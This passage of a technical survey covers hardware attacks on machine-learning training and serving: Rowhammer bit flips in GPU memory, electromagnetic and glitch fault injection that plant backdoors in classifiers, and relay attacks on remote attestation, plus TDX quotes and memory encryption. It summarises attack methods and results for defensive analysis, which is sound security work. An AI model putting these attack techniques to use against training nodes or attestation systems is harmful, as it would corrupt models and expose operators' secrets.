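| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

Guessing at random among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. Flips in the mantissa (a number's significant digits) matter far less than flips in the exponent. In FP16, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by $2^{16}$, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the same weight by about 0.00003. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) also ranks exponent flips first for BF16, another 16-bit format, followed by sign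 flips and then mantissa flips. BF16 has three more exponent bits than FP16, so changing its top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$.

With one of the exponent flips, Lin and colleagues reduced accuracy by over 99% of its original value after only eight placements, on average across the models. They did not achieve this with 32-bit weights, but only because none of their eight bits lined up with the top exponent bit.

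*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) went beyond attacking single weights by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. This gave an ordinary program read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* used this access to remove a single branch instruction from Nvidia's matrix library, which reduced the accuracy of the same five models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Running time changed by less than 7%. A node that checked a hash of its weights would not have detected the attack, because the weights were intact.

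GPUBreach also took control of the host, which would have let an attacker alter code and updates at will. It works even when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can access, is switched on. Two other 2026 attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reach the host's memory, but only when the IOMMU is off. According to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, it is off by default.

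Nvidia's recommended defence was error-correcting memory (ECC), which repairs one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. It slows GDDR cards by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. ECC was enough as long as flips were rare. GPUHammer produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same type of card with ECC off.

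With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors across four banks, at about one an hour, that the card detected but could not repair. Each one stopped all work on the GPU until someone reset it. GPUThor also caused one triple flip, which the error correction changed to a wrong value without raising an alarm. Days of hammering produced only one such silent error, but an error of this kind could enter an update unnoticed. The researchers also took over the host with ECC on, after about four days of preparation.

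GPUThor worked on four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's August 2026 notice, reported in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, advises owners to combine ECC with the IOMMU, monitor error counts and restrict untrusted programs.

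A holder who already controls the host has little use for Rowhammer, since editing the update directly is easier. The attack matters more for honest holders, because a volunteer who rents a share of a GPU, or lets other people's programs run on it, may unknowingly send in damaged updates.

The accuracy figures are all for finished models answering queries, so the effect on training is partly guesswork. Further training might correct a slightly wrong weight. A huge weight would probably produce a huge update, which the aggregator would clip. But clipping scales down the whole update by the same factor, so the node's valid changes would shrink almost to nothing. A NaN has no magnitude to clip, so the server has to check for it separately. A bit flip in the aggregator's own memory could be worse, because it can occur after all the filtering and then be sent to every client.

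Planting a precise backdoor with bit flips is much harder than wrecking a model. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, planted one on real hardware by flipping 10 of a small classifier's 2.2 million bits. The backdoor worked 92% of the time, and ordinary accuracy was still over 89%. But an attacker can't choose the bits freely. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of vulnerable memory cells, whose pattern differs from device to device, and notes that hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't want to flip. These extra flips can stop the backdoor from working.

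### Glitches and pulses

An attacker with physical access to a machine can cause faults that no program could. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired one electromagnetic pulse at a memory chip holding part of an image classifier. The pulse changed roughly 6% to 8% of the bits in a 4-megabyte block. Models with floating-point weights then did little better than guessing, in part because over 1% of the 32-bit weights in the block became NaN. Models with 8-bit integer weights generally fared better, since an 8-bit weight can't exceed 127 however many of its bits flip. Among these, VGG-11, one of the larger networks, stayed close to its original accuracy of 68%.

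A glitch during training can leave a lasting backdoor in the model. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who makes the processor skip an instruction whenever the node trains on examples of one chosen class. The skip forces some neurons to output zero, and the network learns to associate that pattern with the class. After training, the attacker can calculate an input that makes the same neurons output zero, and the model assigns it to the chosen class with high confidence. On handwritten digits, this worked for 60% to 100% of the calculated inputs, with as few as 25 neurons affected, and the model was as accurate as before on normal images.

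Breier and colleagues assumed that the attacker could time the faults correctly. They put the cost of equipment for skipping instructions at under $100, but expected most training to happen on guarded servers, where an attacker would have to cause the faults remotely. A volunteer who keeps the server at home can cause them directly. Breier and colleagues acknowledge that altered software could plant the same backdoor. Inducing faults is worth the extra effort when the aggregator requires an attestation quote, because the measurement still matches the approved program.

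Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, used a physical fault to trigger a backdoor in a neural network. During training, someone plants a backdoor that responds only to an unusual pattern inside the network. The holder of the finished device then produces that pattern with an electromagnetic pulse. Testing the model on suspicious inputs is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the trigger is never in the input.

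### What proof of correct execution would add

Statistical filters can test only whether an update resembles the others. If each node could prove that the approved program had computed its update from a particular set of data, the snowy camera's 3.0 would be acceptable however unusual it looked. Model replacement would also fail, even if attackers were in the majority, because the approved program never multiplies its result by 100. Systems that attest local training aim to provide this proof. In VerifiableFL, trusted hardware signs a record that links the input data, code and output of each training step, which adds less than 10% to training time on the larger models tested.

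Such a record can still be wrong, because a genuine processor will sign an incorrect result if a glitch makes it miscalculate. Zhang and colleagues' system also has trusted hardware sign a record of local training. They say the system doesn't directly defend against fault injection, although some faults may show up as odd execution patterns. Repeating the work on several nodes is a more direct check.

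Even perfect hardware can't detect a false scene. If someone puts a painted plywood lorry in front of a genuine roadside camera, the camera correctly records the light that reaches it, the approved program trains on that image, and the processor signs an accurate record of every step. Attestation doesn't help here because the deception happens before anything the machine can measure. The aggregator still has to rely on limiting each node's influence and comparing its updates with those of other nodes. The best evidence of the deception may come from a second camera on the same road that someone else controls.

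## Remote attestation, from measured boot to admission

Remote attestation can expose a node whose holder has altered the training code. Before sending a model to the node, a developer wants proof of all the software the node has started since power-on. Checking the training script alone isn't enough, because a modified operating system could report one script and run another.

### Measured boot

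Software starts in layers. The firmware loads the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the kernel loads the rest. In a measured boot, each layer hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register. No software can write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the component about to start, $H$ is a hash function, and $\|$ joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero, so after three components it contains

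$$R_3 = H\Big(H\big(H(0 \,\|\, H(c_1)) \,\|\, H(c_2)\big) \,\|\, H(c_3)\Big)$$

Suppose the holder replaces $c_2$ with a malicious version. The honest $c_1$ hashes it before starting it, so the register already holds a wrong value, $R_2'$, when the malicious code begins to run. To hide the change, that code would need some $x$ that brings the register back to the expected result:

$$H(R_2' \,\|\, x) = R_3$$

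With SHA-384, the hash function Intel uses, finding $x$ would take around $2^{384}$ attempts. The malicious component can record a false hash for $c_3$ or anything else it starts, but its own hash is already in the register. Restarting the machine resets the register to zero, but $c_1$ then runs and measures the malicious component again.

No earlier software can measure the first component, so an ordinary server starts the chain with a small piece of firmware that is hard to replace. It keeps the registers in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. That chain covers the host, which a confidential virtual machine should not have to trust. Intel TDX therefore starts a new chain for each virtual machine, which *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes in detail. As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's first pages of memory, Intel's own management software, the TDX module,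 hashes them in 256-byte blocks. The hash also includes each block's address, so moving or editing a block changes the result. The final value, called MRTD, covers the virtual machine's firmware.

After that, the virtual machine extends four runtime registers (RTMRs) as it boots. RTMR 0 covers the firmware's settings, RTMR 1 the kernel and its boot parameters, and RTMR 2 the applications. Intel reserves RTMR 3.

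A register covers only what someone has arranged to measure. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a company's account of its own system, describes a case in which important code went unmeasured. The company runs programs in containers, which start after the virtual machine has launched, so two containers on one machine had identical attestations despite running different code. Either could have fetched the other's secrets. A training script also goes unmeasured unless an earlier, measured layer hashes it before running it.

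### Attester, verifier and relying party

*RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, names the parties in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. The relying party decides whether to deal with that machine, and the verifier examines the evidence on the relying party's behalf. When a volunteer's server applies to join a training run, the attester is the server's confidential virtual machine and the relying party is the service that holds the model key. The verifier may be an outside company or another of the developer's programs.

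A separate verifier is useful because examining the evidence is laborious. According to one draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to do this. The verifier needs fresh evidence containing the random challenge it sent (the nonce), endorsements such as the chip maker's certificates, and the measurements that approved software should produce (reference values).

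The software's developer supplies the reference values. Every new kernel changes RTMR 1, so the developer has to publish new values with each release. The developer also has to withdraw the old values, or a holder could install an old version with unpatched security holes and still pass attestation.

### How a TDX machine signs a quote

Producing a quote involves two small enclaves that Intel supplies and a chain of keys:

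1. The virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report and passes it 64 bytes of its own choosing, which go into a field called REPORTDATA. The processor adds the TDX module's version and measurement. It then protects the report with a code computed from a secret key that never leaves the processor, so only the same machine can check it.
2. The quoting enclave checks this code and signs the report with the attestation key. The result is the quote, which anyone can check.
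3. The quoting enclave generated the attestation key itself, so outsiders have no reason yet to trust it. A second enclave confirms that the quoting enclave is genuine and signs the public half of the attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK).
4. The PCK comes from secrets in the hardware. When the operator registers the machine, Intel checks that its processors and firmware are in good standing and issues a certificate for the PCK.

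The verifier checks this chain in reverse, from Intel's certificate to the PCK, the attestation key and the quote, and confirms that Intel has not revoked any of the keys. The chain can be trusted only if the attestation key stays secret, and researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines in 2025.

As Rezabek and colleagues explain, the PCK depends on the machine's firmware level as well as its identity. A machine with outdated firmware can't derive the key for a newer level, so it can't pass as up to date. However, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found that when an operator patches the processor's microcode (its internal control program) on a running machine, the change doesn't appear in quotes until the quoting enclave restarts. In the meantime, customers have to take the operator's word that the patch is in place.

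AMD's SEV-SNP has fewer steps. A security processor signs the report directly, with a key that its firmware derives from the firmware version and secrets unique to the chip. SEV-SNP measures the virtual machine at launch but has no runtime registers like Intel's, so measuring a training script requires something extra, such as a TPM emulated in software.

Neither report covers the GPU. An Nvidia GPU with confidential mode signs a separate report on its firmware and settings, using a key that Nvidia certifies. The verifier needs this report and the virtual machine's, plus some assurance that both come from the same machine. One way to provide that assurance is for measured software in the virtual machine to check the GPU's report before using the GPU.

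### Admitting a training node

Suppose a volunteer offers a GPU server that supports TDX. The developer has built a virtual machine image, calculated its measurements, and sent the volunteer the image and an encrypted copy of the model. The image hashes the training script and its settings into RTMR 2 before it runs the script. It also generates a key pair for its network connection and fills REPORTDATA with

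$$H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{public key})$$

The table gives the developer's requirements and three quotes that fail, with invented version numbers and invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Check | Required | Old TDX module | Altered script | Yesterday's quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates lead back to Intel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TDX module version | 7 or higher | **5** | 7 | 7 |
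| Virtual firmware (MRTD) | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| Firmware settings (RTMR 0) | 90c2 | 90c2 | 90c2 | 90c2 |
| Kernel and boot parameters (RTMR 1) | 5be7 | 5be7 | 5be7 | 5be7 |
| Training script and settings (RTMR 2) | d418 | d418 | **07aa** | d418 |
| REPORTDATA fits the nonce and key | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The node with the old TDX module has a genuine signature and an accurate version number. It fails only because the developer has set a minimum version, perhaps after Intel fixed a flaw in version 5. A verifier that checked signatures and hashes but not versions would admit it. (Old firmware inside the virtual machine is a different matter, and would change MRTD.)

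In the next column, the holder has changed one line of the script, perhaps to train on a tenth of the data. Nodes usually send a log of their measurements with the quote, so the verifier can see which component changed. The holder could edit the log to list the approved script. But when the verifier runs the edited log through the extension rule, it gets d418, which doesn't match the 07aa in the signed register.

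Yesterday's quote is genuine in every respect, but it contains yesterday's nonce.

If everything matches, the key service sends the model key, and the node decrypts the model inside the virtual machine. A node that fails has only the encrypted file. Confidential AI proposes the same arrangement for a company that licenses an expensive model to a customer and wants to prevent copying. In that design, the approved program gets no key if someone starts it with different arguments. This restriction is also useful in training, where a changed setting can do as much harm as changed code.

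### Relaying a genuine quote

A nonce proves that a quote is recent, but not that it comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. A volunteer could exploit this with two servers, one running the approved virtual machine and the other running any software the volunteer chooses. The second server applies to join, forwards the nonce to the first, and presents the first server's quote as its own. If REPORTDATA contains only the nonce, every check succeeds and the model key goes to the second server. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of such relay attacks.

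This is why REPORTDATA in the example also covers the public key that the node uses for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. The second server can forward the quote, but it can't complete the connection without the matching private key, which is inside the first server's enclave. It also can't get a suitable quote for its own key. The volunteer can start another virtual machine and have it request a quote with any REPORTDATA, but that machine's measurements wouldn't match the expected values.

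The defence depends on the private key staying in the enclave. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined what happens when it doesn't. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and tested seven ways of tying a quote to a TLS connection during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens it. The seven use four ingredients, alone or combined:

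- the random number in the client's opening message
- a separate nonce for attestation
- the server's public key
- the "early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message

The order of the handshake explains why none of the seven values prevented relay attacks. The client sends a value $g^x$, the server answers with $g^y$, and both compute the shared secret $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper can't compute. The client doesn't know who the server is until afterwards, when the server signs the conversation with its private key. The keys that encrypt the data depend on $g^{xy}$, but none of the seven values does.

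An attacker who has the server's private key can therefore carry out the key exchange with the client, obtain a quote from the genuine server, and sign the conversation with the stolen key. The client accepts the quote and encrypts its data with keys that the attacker also has. When the quote is tied only to a nonce, the attacker doesn't need the private key. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports that Meta used such a design for its AI despite an extensive outside review. Meta's revised specification combines a nonce with the public key, as in the admission example, and that combination is still one of the seven.

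### Diverting a connection

In a diversion attack, unlike a relay attack, the attacker steers a connection intended for one server to another machine that they have compromised, and that machine passes attestation by itself. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, analyses this problem, and the relay study started from a version of the protocol with diversion already fixed. Press reports such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) treat the two attacks as one.

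In federated learning, the phones' connection to the aggregator is an obvious target for diversion. If a phone checks only that it has reached a genuine enclave running the approved aggregator code, a single compromised machine anywhere could take the place of the one in the guarded data centre. Sakurai points out that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. Volunteers' machines fit that description, so the phone also needs to know which server it has reached, for example from an ordinary certificate in the server's name.

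### How serious the flaw is

The public record of the relay flaw, CVE-2026-33697, covers CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI, and lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker needs physical access or an advanced software attack to extract the private key. Sardar and colleagues describe easier routes, such as an operator supplying the key from outside the enclave or a bug in the code leaking it.

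Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, add poor random numbers to the list. If a virtual machine's random number generator returns to an earlier state, it may produce the same secret key again. This is a particular concern for nodes whose holders can restart them from saved copies.

However, someone who can extract a private key from their own node's enclave can probably also extract the model key once it arrives, so a volunteer who only wants the model may gain little from the relay attack. The attack is more useful against somebody else's server, where stealing a key once could let the attacker intercept later connections.

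Van Lare, of the security company Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the flaw affects one way of tying a quote to a connection, not hardware attestation itself. Anjuna sells an alternative, but the claim is correct. The flaw can still lead a developer to send a model key to the wrong machine.

Some products had cruder faults. In August 2026, the makers of CoCoS disclosed that its software could accept an AMD report with an empty REPORT_DATA field, which gives no protection against replay or relay. In September, Privasys switched to attesting after the handshake, while Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's AI and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as vulnerable. Two weeks later, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) recorded another flaw in Contrast and rated it critical.

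### Attesting after the handshake

The main proposed repair is to wait until the handshake is over. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, a draft internet standard, tie the quote to

$$b = H(\text{public key} \,\|\, e)$$

where $e$ is a 32-byte value that both ends derive from the secrets of their finished connection and from a context chosen for this request. That context can include the verifier's nonce.

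An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine node, each with its own secrets. The client computes $e_1$ for its connection and requires a quote that contains it. The genuine node computes $e_2$ for the other connection, so its quote doesn't match. Stealing the node's private key doesn't help, because the two connections still have different secrets.

The draft forbids sending application data before attestation finishes. It also forbids resuming an earlier TLS session, since a resumed session could carry data before the check was complete. The enclave must contain the TLS software, and the measurements must cover that software. Outsiders must also be unable to make the node produce a quote for a value they supply, since the attacker could otherwise request one with $e_1$.

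A developer can repeat the exchange at any time with a new context, which is useful in a training run that lasts for weeks. Sardar and colleagues argue that long connections need repeated attestation anyway, so attesting during the handshake as well only adds complexity. Their formal analysis of the new method was still unfinished in July 2026, so the method hasn't yet had the kind of scrutiny that exposed flaws in the old ones.

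Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose a fix that requires no changes to existing applications or TLS libraries. Their system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's Diffie-Hellman share $g^y$ originated inside the confidential virtual machine and blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. The server picks a new $y$ for each connection, so a stolen long-term key is not enough to impersonate it.

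### What a valid quote leaves open

The approved code may still have bugs, and a quote won't show whether someone has exploited one. The registers record only what the node loaded, so they stay the same if someone later takes over the training program. Even a new quote will still match the approved values.

A quote also doesn't show that the program's inputs are true. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes a similar distinction for an AI that scores funding applications. Attestation can show that the right model processed the unaltered application, but not that the score was good. Even the first part is harder to show for a federated client, because the holder can invent the data. An admission quote doesn't cover the training run that follows, which needs separate attestation.

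The quote doesn't show where the machine is, and a cloud operator can later move the running virtual machine to another server, a process called live migration. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* notes that nothing alerts the virtual machine if the firmware underneath it is different after the move. Intel supplies a reference version of the program that handles the transfer, but TDX did not check that the operator was using it, so customers had to verify the program and the operator's migration policy themselves. Intel has proposed moving this function into the TDX module, out of the operator's control.

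An ordinary quote doesn't identify who holds the machine, and some holders can forge one. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged TDX attestation reports using an interposer that takes minutes to install.

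## Enclaves and memory encryption

An enclave's data is plaintext in the registers and caches inside the processor package, where the processor checks every access to block other software. The processor encrypts the data before sending it to the memory chips. An interposer like the one in DDRop sits outside the package, so the access checks don't apply to it and only the encryption protects the data from it. Most server processors use a weaker kind of encryption than Intel's first enclaves did.

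### Keeping the host out

The hypervisor assigns physical memory to each virtual machine using tables that translate the virtual machine's addresses into physical locations. A hostile hypervisor could edit those tables so that an enclave reads a different page from the one it wrote.

AMD's answer in SEV-SNP is the Reverse Map Table, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain in detail. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at which of that machine's addresses the page belongs, and whether the machine has accepted it. Suppose a virtual machine stores a secret at its address A, and the hypervisor wants A to lead to another page:

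1. The hypervisor assigns the new page to the virtual machine at address A, since the owner and address would otherwise fail the check.
2. The instruction that makes this assignment always marks the page as not yet accepted.
3. When the virtual machine reads A, the processor finds an unaccepted page and raises an exception instead of returning data.
4. The virtual machine accepted A long ago, so it can conclude that someone has swapped the page, and it should stop.

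The defence fails if the virtual machine responds to the exception by accepting the page again. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's private pages. It does not check the hypervisor's reads, on the reasoning that they would return only ciphertext.

Intel TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) keep similar ownership tables, according to *CAEC* (2025). SGX, Intel's older design, protects part of an application instead of a virtual machine. All SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so only the access checks isolate them from each other.

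Whoever controls the host can still learn a good deal from outside by choosing when the enclave runs, interrupting it, and timing what happens in between. Asad and colleagues list such side channels among the things that SEV-SNP isn't guaranteed to stop.

### Secret, unaltered and up to date

Memory protection can offer three guarantees, and a product may have one without the others. Confidentiality means an outsider can't read what the enclave wrote. Integrity means an outsider can't make the enclave read a value it never wrote. Memory freshness means a read returns the latest value, so an outsider can't substitute an older one.

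An aggregator might count how many times it has used each person's data and stop at 100. With confidentiality alone, an attacker on the memory bus can't read the count but can overwrite it with random bits. Integrity prevents that, but the attacker could still record the encrypted count when it is 3 and put that old value back when the count reaches 99. Only freshness prevents this.

Replay can also undermine attestation. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes an attacker who loads a forged enclave, records its encrypted memory, then loads the genuine enclave and overwrites its memory with the recording. The processor would run the forged code while reporting the genuine enclave's measurement.

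### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

Current server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a close relative. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. As *SEVurity* (2020) explains, XTS reduces to a simple form for memory, because a 64-byte line divides evenly into such blocks:

$$C = E(P \oplus T) \oplus T$$

Here $P$ is the plaintext block, $C$ is the ciphertext, $E$ is AES with a secret key, and $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR. The tweak $T$ is a secret value that depends on the block's physical address. Since every address has its own $T$, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses, and a block copied to another address decrypts to nonsense.

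Nothing in the formula depends on time. While the key stays the same, writing the same $P$ to the same address always produces the same $C$. Suppose a program keeps a variable that is either 0 or 1 in a block of its own, with zeros in the remaining bytes. With invented ciphertexts cut to four characters, an eavesdropper might record this:

| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
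| 1 | A | 0 | 5c1e |
| 2 | A | 1 | b907 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 5c1e |
| 4 | A | 0 | 5c1e |
| 5 | B | 0 | e24a |

The eavesdropper can see that writes 1, 3 and 4 stored the same value and write 2 stored a different one, even without knowing the key or the values. If they know any one of the values at A, perhaps because the program always starts with 0, they know the other three. They learn nothing from the write to B until they have watched B for a while too.

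A block of eight 16-bit model parameters has too many possible values for anyone to build such a dictionary, so this is not a practical way to steal a model directly. Keys are more exposed. AMD's guidance on ciphertext visibility (2022) gives the example of a common procedure for making digital signatures, in which the program goes through the secret number bit by bit and swaps two stored values when the current bit calls for it. Anyone who can see whether the ciphertexts changed can tell whether the swap happened, and so can read off the bits. This matters for attestation because an attestation key is a signing key.

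Software can partly defend itself. AMD suggests either storing 8 bytes of data beside 8 bytes of padding that changes at every write, which doubles the memory needed, or writing each result to a new address. Intel (2026), in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, warns that adding a random value once is not enough, because it only makes the dictionary larger. Developers have to apply these measures to every sensitive variable, including those in third-party libraries.

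### Counters and trees

The first version of SGX, which Intel built into ordinary desktop and laptop processors, did not have this weakness. It gave every 64-byte line a version number that changes at each write, and encrypted the data as

$$C = P \oplus E(x \,\|\, v)$$

where $x$ is the address and $v$ is the version. Writing 0 twice to the same place now gives two unrelated ciphertexts.

This method needs an integrity check because flipping one bit of $C$ flips the same bit of $P$. With XTS, the same change scrambles the whole 16-byte block, which is harder to exploit. SGX therefore stored a 56-bit message authentication code (MAC) with each line, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. The MAC covered the ciphertext, address and version.

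There are too many version numbers to keep on the chip, so they go into ordinary memory as well. An attacker can then put back an old ciphertext with its old version number and MAC, and the three will match.

The solution is to store the version numbers in a tree. Eight version numbers fit in a 64-byte line along with a MAC. That MAC depends on a counter one level up, which changes whenever any of the eight version numbers changes. Eight of these counters share another line, and so on. An attacker who restores an old version number must also restore the counter above it, then the one above that, up to counters inside the processor that the attacker can't change. A Merkle tree does the same job with hashes instead of counters.

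If any MAC doesn't match, the processor stops all memory traffic and the machine hangs. The attacker must therefore reboot the machine after every failed forgery, and the processor uses new keys after each restart. Gueron calculated that an attacker guessing MACs would need about 2 million years on average, even at one attempt per millisecond.

### Why servers dropped the tree

Each level of an eight-way tree has one-eighth as many lines as the level below. To cover $M$ bytes of memory in 64-byte lines, the number of levels is

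$$L = \left\lceil \log_8 \frac{M}{64} \right\rceil$$

For 512 megabytes, $M/64$ is $2^{23}$, or about 8 million lines. Seven levels cover only $8^7 = 2^{21}$ of them, so the tree needs eight. A terabyte has $2^{34}$ lines and needs 12 levels. Without caching, the processor would have to check a counter at every level each time it read a line.

Storing the tree's upper levels on the chip shortens the walk. Client SGX reserved 128 megabytes by default, of which enclaves could use 96. That would have required seven levels, but Intel replaced the top three with 4 kilobytes of on-chip storage. A read then took six trips to memory in the worst case: one for the data, one for its MAC and four for counters. A small cache of recent counters often reduced this to two.

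With the same 4 kilobytes of on-chip storage, a tree covering a terabyte would have nine levels in memory. To return to four levels, the processor would need 32 megabytes of on-chip storage for counters alone. The client layout also used a quarter of the reserved memory for counters and MACs, which would be 256 gigabytes on a terabyte.

In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain why the company gave up the tree on servers. Customers had started to put whole applications into enclaves, and fetching the counters took too much memory bandwidth. Intel considered caching and other remedies, then switched to plain encryption, which adds only a small delay to each access. Johnson and colleagues state that server SGX has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks, and that its encryption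 is only meant to withstand an attacker who sees the ciphertext once.

The published measurements don't allow a clean comparison of the two methods. Gueron found an average slowdown of 5.5% with the tree, ranging from 2.2% to 14%, but tested a Go-playing program that fitted entirely into protected memory. Wang, Kotra and colleagues (2024), in *Counter-light Memory Encryption*, found that encryption without counters slowed programs by an average of 9% on an Intel server, but they chose programs that jump around in memory, which fetching counters would slow even more. According to the same paper, newer ways of packing counters reduce the storage needed to between 1.6% and 3.2% of memory, but the bandwidth problem remains.

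Freshness may be possible on large machines. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes a research design based on secret sharing that detects replay and runs only 10% slower than AES-XTS. For now, servers with TDX or SEV-SNP do not protect memory against physical replay.

### Intel's two integrity modes

In logical integrity mode, one of TDX's two modes, the processor stores an ownership bit for every 64-byte line, usually in the spare bits of error-correcting memory. The bit is 1 if a TDX virtual machine or the TDX module wrote the line and 0 if other software did. When the host reads a line marked 1, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If a virtual machine reads one of its own lines and the bit is 0, something else must have overwritten the line. The processor then returns the fixed pattern and marks the data as poisoned so that the virtual machine can't use it unknowingly.

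Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit MAC to each line. The MAC covers the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit, so it detects data that someone has altered or moved, as well as bits flipped by Rowhammer. The MAC uses bits that would otherwise hold error-correcting code, so the machine can't repair as many ordinary memory faults. Intel offers this mode on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores.

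Neither mode detects physical replay. The MAC has no version number, so an old line with its old MAC passes the check. Intel's own summary of the protection against physical attacks is brief:

| Protection against physical attacks | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | No | Partial |
| Replay protection | No | No |

Both modes do protect against replay by software, because the processor controls which software can reach a line. This works only if each physical location has a single address. Otherwise, the host could bypass the checks through a second, unprotected address. Firmware therefore looks for these duplicate addresses, or aliases, at boot, and AMD has added a similar check whose completion appears in the attestation report. However, a holder with an interposer can create an alias after the check has finished.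 Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025) recommends cryptographic integrity as additional protection against this.

### AMD's ciphertext hiding

SEV-SNP originally let the hypervisor read its guests' ciphertext, so the eavesdropper in the example with 0 and 1 could be a program. Wilke notes in a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck that SGX and TDX stop host software from both reading and writing ciphertext, while SEV-SNP stopped only writing. Wilke used this read access to extract information from SEV-SNP virtual machines without touching the hardware.

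AMD's remedy, available since its Zen 5 processors, is ciphertext hiding. The memory controller gives ciphertext only to its owner. According to *KVM*, the Linux patch that supports the feature, the host sees the constant value 0xff instead. The patch leaves the feature off by default, but a virtual machine can require it in its launch policy and the attestation report shows whether it is active, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the operator to enable it.

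Ciphertext hiding is a good defence against a cloud provider's compromised hypervisor, but it protects less than its name suggests. It doesn't change the data on the memory bus, and an interposer can read that data without going through the memory controller's access checks. The feature therefore offers no protection against a volunteer who probes the bus.

### Seven designs compared

The table compares the main TEEs on servers, phones and personal computers. "Detects stale data" refers to detection when an attacker physically changes the contents of memory. TDX and SEV-SNP are also designed to prevent replay by attackers who use only software.

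| Design | What it isolates | Memory encryption | Detects stale data | Physical attacks the vendor excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | Part of an application | Yes, with counters | Yes | Those inside the processor package |
| Server SGX | An application or part of one | Yes, AES-XTS | No | Interposers |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Yes, AES-XTS | No | Interposers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Yes, AES-XTS or similar | No | Interposers, memory probing, voltage glitches, opening the chip |
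| Arm TrustZone | A second operating system and its programs | Up to the chip maker | Up to the chip maker | Vary by device |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Yes | Up to the chip maker | Vary by chip |
| Apple Secure Enclave | A separate processor that runs Apple's code | Yes | Yes, since the A11 chip | No comparable list |

The two Arm entries are vague because Arm licenses its designs to other companies, which build the chips. Arm requires memory encryption for CCA, but *CCX* (2026) notes that protection against physical attacks on memory depends on the implementation. Arm sets a stricter rule for the monitor, the most privileged software in CCA. According to Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support*, the monitor's code must run entirely from on-chip memory, which an interposer can't reach.

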